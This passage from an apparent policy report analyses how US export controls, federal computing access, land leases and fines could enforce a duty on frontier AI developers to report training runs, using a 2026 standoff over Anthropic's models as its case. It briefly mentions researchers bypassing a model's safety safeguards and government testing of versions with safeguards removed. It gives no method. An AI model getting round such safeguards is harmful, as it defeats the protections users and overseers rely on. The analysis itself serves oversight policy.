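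In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse every such licence for China and began to review applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible, but not its newer Blackwell models. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing, and show that the buyer had procedures against unauthorised remote use. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the exporter supplied to American customers. Data centres in most allied countries need no licence unless a Chinese company or another restricted buyer is behind them. The interim rule of November 16 extended the controls, targeting Chinese developers who rent chips overseas.

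The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export chips almost anywhere, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Under these rules, the firm that needs the licence is usually a chip maker, a server maker or a cloud provider moving equipment to its own data centre abroad. The developer that will train on the chips may not be a party to the application. If the government tried to punish a developer by refusing a licence, Nvidia would therefore lose a sale, while the developer would lose only the use of one foreign data centre and could probably rent another.

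A single letter from BIS can cause an exporter large losses. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia is-informed letters about chips for China as recently as 2025. One that April required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Nvidia had not broken any rule, and BIS aimed the letter at buyers in China.

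BIS could target the penalty more precisely by refusing only export applications that name the non-reporting developer as the user of the chips. This would work best against Cloud Firm B, which trains models and exports equipment to its own overseas data centres. It would not affect Start-up C, which rents its computing in the United States and has no foreign customers, unless BIS also stopped the firm from sharing technology with foreign employees.

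A denial order would apply directly to Developer A, but the firm could still buy chips for its data centre in Texas, because a domestic sale is not an export. The order would prevent it from sending model weights or servers abroad and might make it difficult to employ foreign researchers. Whether it would also cut off the $9 billion from foreign customers depends on whether a customer in Paris who queries a model running in Texas is receiving an export. BIS had long treated such remote use as outside its rules, but it changed that position without warning in June 2026.

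### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two closely related models on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block such work. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

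At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a separate licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

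Lutnick's order applied to foreigners, not American citizens, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it could only comply by switching off both models for everyone worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its older models would stay available. Any developer that sells through ordinary online accounts would face the same problem, so an export sanction against one could easily also become a domestic ban.

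Lutnick's official reason was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not present evidence for this risk. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted the letter by reporting that they had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as claiming that the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

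Anthropic was in a good position to judge the flaw but had a commercial reason to play it down. The government never published the technical case that would have settled the matter. The open letter is better evidence for Anthropic's side than the company's own statement, because many of the signatories would have had to defend their companies against any real cyber weapon.

### Is answering a question an export?

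Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a rule that lets BIS tell a firm it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

Mayer Brown identifies several problems with this. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered the whole world. Commerce had also never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Most importantly, BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, that customers who use software remotely do not receive an export if no technology or source code is transferred to them.

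A deemed export requires the release of controlled technology to a foreign national, so the legal argument is mostly about what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see only the model's answers, not its weights or design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

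The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than they seem to, because a rival laboratory can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions. This technique is known as distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. The comparison with object code weakens this argument, because the rules do not treat something as released merely because someone could laboriously copy it.

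Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. He distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw. Some outputs could also qualify as technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote a working attack on a power grid for a user abroad, the developer would arguably have exported technology.

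That would support a licence requirement for answers that help with cyberattacks, but it is much less clear that it supports a ban on every answer to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, lost a tool it used for legal work. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, which was the fact in dispute.

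The House has also acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions.

Legion sued on June 23. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the controls ended. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm has a stake in its criticism of the government. No court ruled on whether remote access is an export.

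The effect of an export penalty on a developer that fails to report its training depends heavily on this unanswered question. If BIS's old view is right, Developer A could lose its export privileges and still sell online to most of its foreign customers, as long as it ran the models in the United States. If Lutnick's view is right, a denial order could remove about 30 per cent of its revenue, or more if it had to shut out American users as well. A reporting law that relied on export penalties would need to specify which view applies.

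### No interagency review

Unlike a normal licence refusal, the June letter did not go through several departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global. He denied that officials had acted because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

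Kessler was right that BIS does not normally put is-informed letters through the licensing procedure. But Lutnick had also relied on the emerging technology provision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent to Lutnick on June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether he had followed that provision's interagency and public notice process. They also asked what evidence he had of military intelligence use, whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

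An appeal under the EAR would have been of little use, because a firm takes its objection to a BIS decision to the Under Secretary, and this letter came from his superior, the Secretary.

Five Democratic senators asked many of the same questions on August 3, more than a month after the controls had ended. They asked what standards the administration used to decide that a model was a national security risk, and how a company could challenge a restriction. They also warned that unpredictable controls would encourage customers to adopt Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European politicians had already called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own systems.

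### Eighteen days, then a bargain

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after the June 12 letter. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline until he lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models were back on July 1.

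Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, the company introduced a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government access to frontier models before release and computing power for joint research. SecurityBrief reports that Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score the severity of such bypasses, and set up a team to monitor reports of them around the clock.

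According to Sobhan, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He can therefore shut off Anthropic's foreign sales again if it learns of malicious activity and does not report it. This is probably the nearest the United States has come to making a developer's export rights depend on reporting. It is far from a general duty, because it binds one company, does not mention training runs and has no stated deadline or definition of a reportable event. There is also no published test for when the controls would return.

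The threat also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review in President Trump's June executive order. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration.

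The episode is good evidence that export controls can make a large developer negotiate. Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's terms for months over a contract worth at most $100 million a year, but it reached terms with the Commerce Department in less than three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to give up two principles, while Commerce wanted security measures that the company largely favoured. Still, the speed suggests that losing its newest models everywhere hurt Anthropic far more than losing one customer.

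Anthropic does not seem to have published what the shutdown cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue in May at more than $47 billion, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. The actual loss must have been much smaller, since the older models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. If Lutnick's letter had covered all of Anthropic's models, it could have cost the company more in a month than its Pentagon agreement was worth in two years.

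The episode offers a precedent for enforcing a reporting law, but it also shows a risk. Anthropic had shown the government its models before release, the kind of disclosure a reporting law is meant to secure, and three days after the launch it received the most severe export restriction Commerce had ever placed on an AI company. If developers conclude that disclosure leads to a shutdown, they have a reason to disclose less. A reporting law could reduce that fear by limiting what officials can do with the information, much as the House defence bill would protect contractors that report incidents in good faith.

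### Would section 8 of the FRONTIER Act prevent a repeat?

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the June 18 letter, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Section 8 of the US House text would create a separate emergency procedure with several features that the June letter lacked.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm above the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary finding. The Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this by explaining in writing why the danger was too close to wait.

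A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer could see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and could renew it only by making new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

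Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the bill's maximum penalty for failing to report, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover later versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, new models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

Only section 8 would let a federal official, including the President, limit a developer's work on a frontier model or its release on the ground that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not grant this power unless they referred to section 8. A developer could sue in Washington to stop an action that broke this rule.

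This exclusivity clause has a serious gap when applied to the events of June. Lutnick claimed that foreign military intelligence might use Fable 5, not that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. A future Secretary could write the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason hid the real one, using statements like Sacks's about a cyber weapon. Courts vary in their willingness to question the government's stated reason, as the two rulings on the Pentagon's designations showed.

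The clause could encourage officials to be vague. An official who said they feared a catastrophe would have to use section 8, prove the case at a hearing and state how the order would end, while one who cited only diversion to foreign spies could use export law, with no hearing or deadline. Congress could remove this incentive by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of its capabilities, whatever harm the official had in mind. That would also stop BIS from using export controls against a model that would greatly help a foreign army but would not kill 50 people at once.

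Even if the clause worked perfectly, it might not have helped Anthropic much. A provisional order could have taken both models offline on the same evening. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary could have waited until July 13 to decide, nearly two weeks after the real controls ended. The bill would also stop courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a customer such as Legion could not have sued in June to argue that the Secretary had exceeded his powers under section 8.

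In a longer dispute, the bill would have given Anthropic a written explanation and access to the evidence, and the Secretary could not have left the controls in place "until further notice". He might also have struggled to justify a final order, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk concerns weapons help that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do the same thing.

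Section 8 would have almost no effect on penalties for not reporting. Its exclusivity clause would not block a denial order, licence revocation or debarment against Developer A for hiding a training run, because those penalties would have a different ground, the breach of a reporting duty. But if BIS denied Developer A's export privileges because its hidden model might be about to cause a disaster, the developer could argue that BIS should have used section 8, and a court might overturn the order.

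The Secretary also could not use section 8 as a substitute for a reporting penalty, because he would have to identify the model and describe the development or use that makes it dangerous. The Secretary would know neither if Developer A had successfully concealed the run.

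## Would losing government computing power matter to a frontier developer?

BIS can penalise a developer only through its exports, but inside the United States the government also offers AI companies time on some of the world's largest supercomputers, land for data centres, and tests of their models for dangers that only people with security clearances can fully assess. Officials could refuse any of these to a developer that hid a training run. The largest developers would hardly notice losing the computing time, because they control far more computing power than the government does. Losing land could hurt them more, but that threat weakens once a developer has signed a lease.

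### What officials could withdraw

The Energy Department's national laboratories have the three largest supercomputers in the country. El Capitan, in California, mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. Researchers compete for time on the other two, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois, and generally pay nothing if they publish their results.

Companies can also buy time on Lux, a smaller machine for AI work that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. OLCF, the part of the laboratory that runs Lux, reserves half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year for government science. A node-hour is one hour on a server with eight AI chips. Paying users get the other half, in projects that last from six months to five years. AMD, which supplied the chips and some of the money for Lux, is one of the paying users.

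The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free computing time, data and access to commercial models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in 2024. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a new operations centre for NAIRR, with help from a similar centre in Texas.

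The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, applies AI to science, energy and national security. Companies take part by signing a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department, joining a consortium, or winning project funding. The department also offers federal land for private data centres, and the Commerce Department tests unreleased models.

| Benefit | Who receives it | Could officials end it because the firm broke another law? |
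|---|---|---|
| Time on Energy Department supercomputers | Researchers who win a competition, and firms that pay | Probably, by giving notice or refusing the next application |
| NAIRR | Mostly university researchers | Probably, by refusing or not renewing a project |
| Genesis Mission partnership | Technology firms, universities and laboratories | A memorandum, easily; a funded project, only as its agreement allows |
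| Federal land | Firms that win a competition and negotiate a lease | Only if the lease provides for it |
| Joint testing | Leading AI developers | Probably, because the arrangement is voluntary |

No federal law yet requires developers to report training runs, so these agreements are unlikely to list failure to report as a reason for termination. Officials often wouldn't need such a clause. The Energy Department's standard agreements for outside users have generally let either side withdraw on written notice. Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the award's terms allow it. In 2025 agencies relied on this provision to cancel thousands of research grants, mostly without accusing the researchers of breaking any rules.

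The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, a template for Genesis funding, has separate sections on reporting and termination. The department could add an AI reporting condition to the template without new legislation, but the condition would bind only firms that accepted the funding.

### The largest federal and private machines

TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, records how much power most of them use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computers in the largest private AI data centres can draw.

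| System | Who runs or uses it | Power in megawatts (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Energy Department | 30 |
| Frontier | Energy Department | 25 |
| Aurora | Energy Department | 39 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, which also rents to others | 946 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 |

New Carlisle can draw about 11 times as much power as the three federal machines together. The comparison is rough, because the TOP500 figures are measured consumption, while Epoch AI infers capacity from evidence such as satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Even if New Carlisle's capacity were lower by that factor, it would still be about eight times the power draw of the three machines. The gap in AI training capacity is probably wider, because the laboratories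 designed their machines mainly for scientific simulations, which need more precise and therefore slower arithmetic.

The government is building larger systems. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes plans for Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each does roughly as much AI computing as two and a half H100s, the older Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit, so Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Solstice will fall further behind the longer it takes to finish.

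A federal machine could still train a model large enough to report. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* gives Lux just over 4,000 chips and a peak speed of 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10^19 operations a second, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI often uses. A developer that bought the whole paid half of the machine for a year and ran the chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 10^26 operations. That many operations would take roughly 14 million chip-hours, which the developer could rent elsewhere for about $42 million at an assumed commercial price of $3 per chip-hour.

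NAIRR is much too small for frontier training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's total capacity at about 5,000 H100s and the computing allocated to AI projects at 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is about 30 times that allocation. The estimate dates from the pilot's early days, and NAIRR has since received more computing, including one million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, according to NSF. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do that much computing in less than an hour.

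### Who would lose most?

Developer A would lose almost nothing if the government barred it from all these machines. It could use its own data centres or rent from a private company. Even close rivals rent to each other. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of SpaceXAI's data centres. Cloud Firm B has its own chips and is more likely to sell computing to the government than to borrow it.

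Start-up C rents all its chips, so losing access might affect it slightly more. A long project on Lux could be useful if commercial clouds were full. But the company could replace even the largest possible Lux project fairly easily, since the $42 million cost is only 3.5 per cent of the $1.2 billion it has already spent.

University groups depend on federal computing far more than frontier developers do. NAIRR serves them directly, and universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis projects, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). A group that lost access might have to drop its research. But UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for the university's staff, describes the pilot's largest training jobs as needing hundreds of chips. A reportable run takes thousands, so these groups would almost never owe a report.

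One exception is a university group that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model. Because the FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in fine-tuning together with that of the original run, the group might arguably have produced a frontier model while adding very little computing itself. If a reporting law didn't exclude such cases, losing access to federal computing could seriously harm a university group that had misread the definition, while barely affecting a company that had hidden a run.

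### Genesis partners give as well as receive

A developer dropped from the Genesis Mission would lose contacts and prestige, but much of the programme's computing comes from the companies. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the programme, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting it. The Senate's draft budget would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. If officials expelled a large developer, they might have to replace its contribution from that budget.

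An expulsion that spread to other programmes would also harm universities. The UCR guide lists free credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among NAIRR's benefits, so a blanket ban on either company would take that company's credits away from researchers who had done nothing wrong.

Officials may already have dropped one developer. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Anthropic among the 24 organisations that signed memorandums in December 2025. By June 2026 the Department of Energy's public list of partners no longer included Anthropic, though it still included AMD, Amazon Web Services, Cerebras and CoreWeave, which had signed at the same time. The department gives no reason. President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology is the obvious explanation, but Judge Lin had blocked that order in March. If this was an exclusion, it required no hearing and apparently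 no announcement. It also didn't visibly hold Anthropic back, since New Carlisle became the world's largest AI data centre the same year.

### Land and permits

Of the items on the list, only federal land is on the scale a frontier developer needs. The Energy Department has picked four sites for private data centres with their own power supplies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. On July 20, the department's nuclear weapons agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1,000 MW data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026), which would nearly match New Carlisle's current capacity. NextEra Energy is to develop 2,000 MW of gas-fired generation at or near Paducah (American Nuclear Society, *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*).

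Neither company trains frontier models. A developer would probably rent space from whoever runs the site, so cancelling the lease would punish Amentum for its customer's failure to report. The department could avoid this by requiring the site's operator to stop serving a developer that had broken the reporting law.

Developers can also build elsewhere. None of the four federal sites is among the five largest data centres that Epoch AI expects, the biggest of which is Microsoft's 2,263 MW project in Wisconsin. Losing a federal site would therefore mostly delay a developer. The delay could still be serious, because seven months is long enough for the largest data centre in the world to double in size.

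Faster permits have a similar value. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power. An agency could deny faster review to a developer that had not reported a training run, but this penalty would work only until the permit was issued.

An agency can sometimes revoke the permit itself, even years later. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew part of a West Virginia coal mine's 2007 permit to dump waste in streams, and a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the agency had that power. But the agency acted because of the damage to the streams. If it revoked a data centre's wetlands permit over an unreported training run, a court would probably call the decision arbitrary, because the law on wetlands doesn't tell officials to consider AI reporting.

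A lease is even harder to cancel, because the government is bound by its own contracts. Two oil companies paid $156 million for drilling rights off North Carolina, and Congress then passed a law that delayed their plans. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give the money back. Congress could pass a law letting the Energy Department evict a developer for not reporting, but applying it to an existing lease might require the government to refund the developer's payments or compensate it for breach of contract.

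Officials can also order work to stop, as the Interior Department did in August 2025 with Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete. A judge allowed work to resume a month later, but the developers said the delay was costing them more than $2 million a day, so an order can be expensive for a company even if it fails in court. An order without legal backing would still be a poor way to enforce a reporting law, because a company on good terms with the government could expect never to receive one.

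A developer that has put billions of dollars of equipment on federal land has more to lose than one that is still negotiating, but the government has less legal power over it. Officials would also be reluctant to leave a half-built data centre and a new power station idle. The department's best chance to require reporting is therefore before it signs a lease. Because the Savannah River lease will be phased, the department could also refuse to release the next piece of land until every developer using the site had filed its reports, but it would need to put that condition in the lease from the start.

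### Joint testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with several leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from across the government can take part, and some of the work is classified.

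The government can help a developer keep its model from revealing nuclear secrets, and the developer can't easily buy that help elsewhere. Private companies may not know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret, so they struggle to check whether a model is revealing them. In 2025, for example, NNSA helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. A developer cut off from such help would have to guess what was dangerous, and its model could be less safe as a result.

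The government would lose more than Developer A if the tests ended. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers never see. These versions let officials see what a model can do if someone gets past its protections. If Developer A had hidden a training run, ending the tests would leave officials knowing even less about the company they had most reason to examine. Developer A might welcome this if it feared what the tests would find.

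Officials could instead keep testing the models but stop sharing the classified results, which would be hard to defend if the results included a dangerous flaw that the developer could fix. The agreements are voluntary, and the developer would also have less reason to keep sending its models.

A more sensible response to concealment would be to require more testing. The Commerce Department has already bargained for this once, in the deal that ended its export controls on Anthropic's models. Commerce could demand it because it had shut off the company's newest products. Threatening to withdraw supercomputer time would not have given it the same bargaining power.

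## Do these sanctions grow with firm size better than fines do?

Losing access to government supercomputers would cost a frontier developer little. Losing contracts or export rights could cost it more, but the lost sales have to be converted to dollars to compare them with a fine. In dollar terms, a ban on foreign sales grows with a developer's revenue about as well as a percentage fine does. A ban on federal contracts usually grows much more slowly, although it can do enormous damage to a firm that depends on the government. These calculations assume that officials impose the penalty, which they may be reluctant to do to a large supplier.

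### When does silence pay?

A developer that cares only about money will report a training run if the expected cost of hiding it is greater than the gain. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning about crime in 1968, and it comes down to one inequality:

p × L > G

Here p is the probability that the government both catches the developer and punishes it, L is the developer's loss from the punishment, and G is its gain from not reporting.

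Suppose Developer A expects a new model to earn $5 billion in its first year, and believes that reporting the training run would lead to questions that delay the launch by 30 days. If the sales from those 30 days are lost rather than postponed, the delay costs about $411 million in revenue. If half of that would have been profit, Developer A gains about $205 million by not reporting. To deter it, the penalty would have to cost more than about $820 million if the chance of punishment is one in four, and more than $2 billion if it is one in ten.

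There seems to be no published estimate of p for training runs. It could be low, because few people outside a company can see a run, and the FRONTIER Act would not protect the employees who can. Research on ordinary crime has generally found that a greater chance of punishment deters more than a harsher punishment, so protecting those employees might deter more than a larger fine would. But that research mostly concerns individuals, and a company with lawyers and accountants may weigh the odds more carefully than an individual offender does.

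The inequality also treats a company as one person, when in fact a company's executives decide whether to report and all its shareholders pay the fine. At Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The other shareholders could not vote them out for hiding a training run, though the founders also own stock and would lose money too.

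### The arithmetic of each penalty

In the formulas below, R is the firm's annual revenue and e is the firm's exposure as a share of R. The margin m is the share of each lost sale that would have been profit, and t is the length of the exclusion in years. K is knock-on losses, such as the loss of private customers who leave without being required to.

| Penalty | Loss to the firm | Loss as a share of annual revenue |
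|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of F | F | F ÷ R, which shrinks as the firm grows |
| Daily fine of f for d days | f × d | (f × d) ÷ R, which also shrinks |
| Turnover-based fine at rate r | r × R | r, whatever the firm's size |
| Exclusion | (e × R × m × t) + K | (e × m × t) + (K ÷ R) |

The exclusion formula includes R, but the loss rises automatically with firm size only if e stays the same. Suppose an agency will spend $100 million a year on AI, whichever developer it chooses. The winner's exposure is $100 million divided by R, so R cancels out and the loss is $100 million × m × t. If m and t are the same, a developer with revenue of $1 billion would lose as much as one with $100 billion, just as it would under a fixed fine.

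A firm's exposure holds steady only if its federal sales grow as fast as its other sales. That is difficult for the most successful developers, because the government's budget is limited. To provide 15 per cent of Anthropic's present revenue, federal agencies would have to spend about $10 billion a year on its models. The government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on all information technology.

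### One company at four sizes

Anthropic's rapid growth makes its accounts a good test. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research page, estimates that the annual rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October, but the company has not confirmed this.

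The table compares three penalties at each firm size. The last column uses Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year and began in July 2025.

| Period | Annual revenue | $1 million a day for a year | Three per cent of revenue | Losing the Pentagon agreement for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 890% of revenue | $1.2 million | No agreement yet |
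| 2024 | $386 million | 95% | $11.6 million | No agreement yet |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 8% | $138 million | 2.2% of revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | $68 billion | 0.5% | $2 billion | 0.15% |

The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year. That is more than seven times what a firm barely over the bill's revenue threshold for large developers would have earned in three years, but it is a small expense for Anthropic in 2026. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal. At 4 per cent annual interest, that money would earn $365 million in about 25 days.

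The Pentagon agreement shrank just as fast relative to the company's annual rate of revenue, which grew nearly fifteenfold between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Losing the full $200 million over two years would equal only 0.3 per cent of one year's revenue at the present rate.

### How much of a lost sale is a loss?

A fine reduces profit by its full amount, and federal tax law generally does not let a company deduct it. A lost sale reduces profit by less than the sale price, because the company no longer has to pay to serve the customer. That saving is hard to estimate for AI developers, whose main expense is computing.

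Anthropic's published profit margins are a poor guide to how much profit it would lose with a customer, because they include the cost of training new models, which it would go on paying. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of about 10 per cent. For the third quarter, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives about 15 per cent, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relays an earlier Bloomberg figure of 11 per cent. Without the adjustments, the company lost money in that quarter.

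The value of m depends on the cost the company could avoid when it loses a sale. According to Daily Sabah, parts of Anthropic's computing agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If a lost customer's capacity sat idle, Anthropic would lose almost the full price of the sale. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic was so short of computing that it bought $5 billion of capacity through expensive short-term deals, Asianet Newsable reports. A company in that position could give the lost customer's capacity to another customer, or buy less, and lose very little.

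Exclusion is a weak penalty during an AI boom, because developers with more customers than chips can easily replace the government's business. It could hurt them badly if demand falls while they still have to pay for computing. The examples below assume a margin of 50 per cent, a round figure between these two extremes. Halving the margin would halve every exclusion loss and leave the fines unchanged.

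### What could the government cut off?

The large public companies publish their sales by country, and Anthropic did so in the filing for its share sale. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so a little over a third came from abroad. OpenAI has put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), so it has not had to publish comparable accounts.

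| Company | Sales outside the United States | Period | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A little over a third | 2025 | Revenue has since multiplied |
| OpenAI | Not published | | |
| Alphabet (Google) | About 51% | 2024 | Mostly advertising |
| Microsoft | About 49% | Year to June 2025 | Includes all software and cloud sales |
| Amazon | About 31% | 2024 | Mostly retail |
| Nvidia | About 53% | Year to January 2025 | Counted by the customer's billing address |

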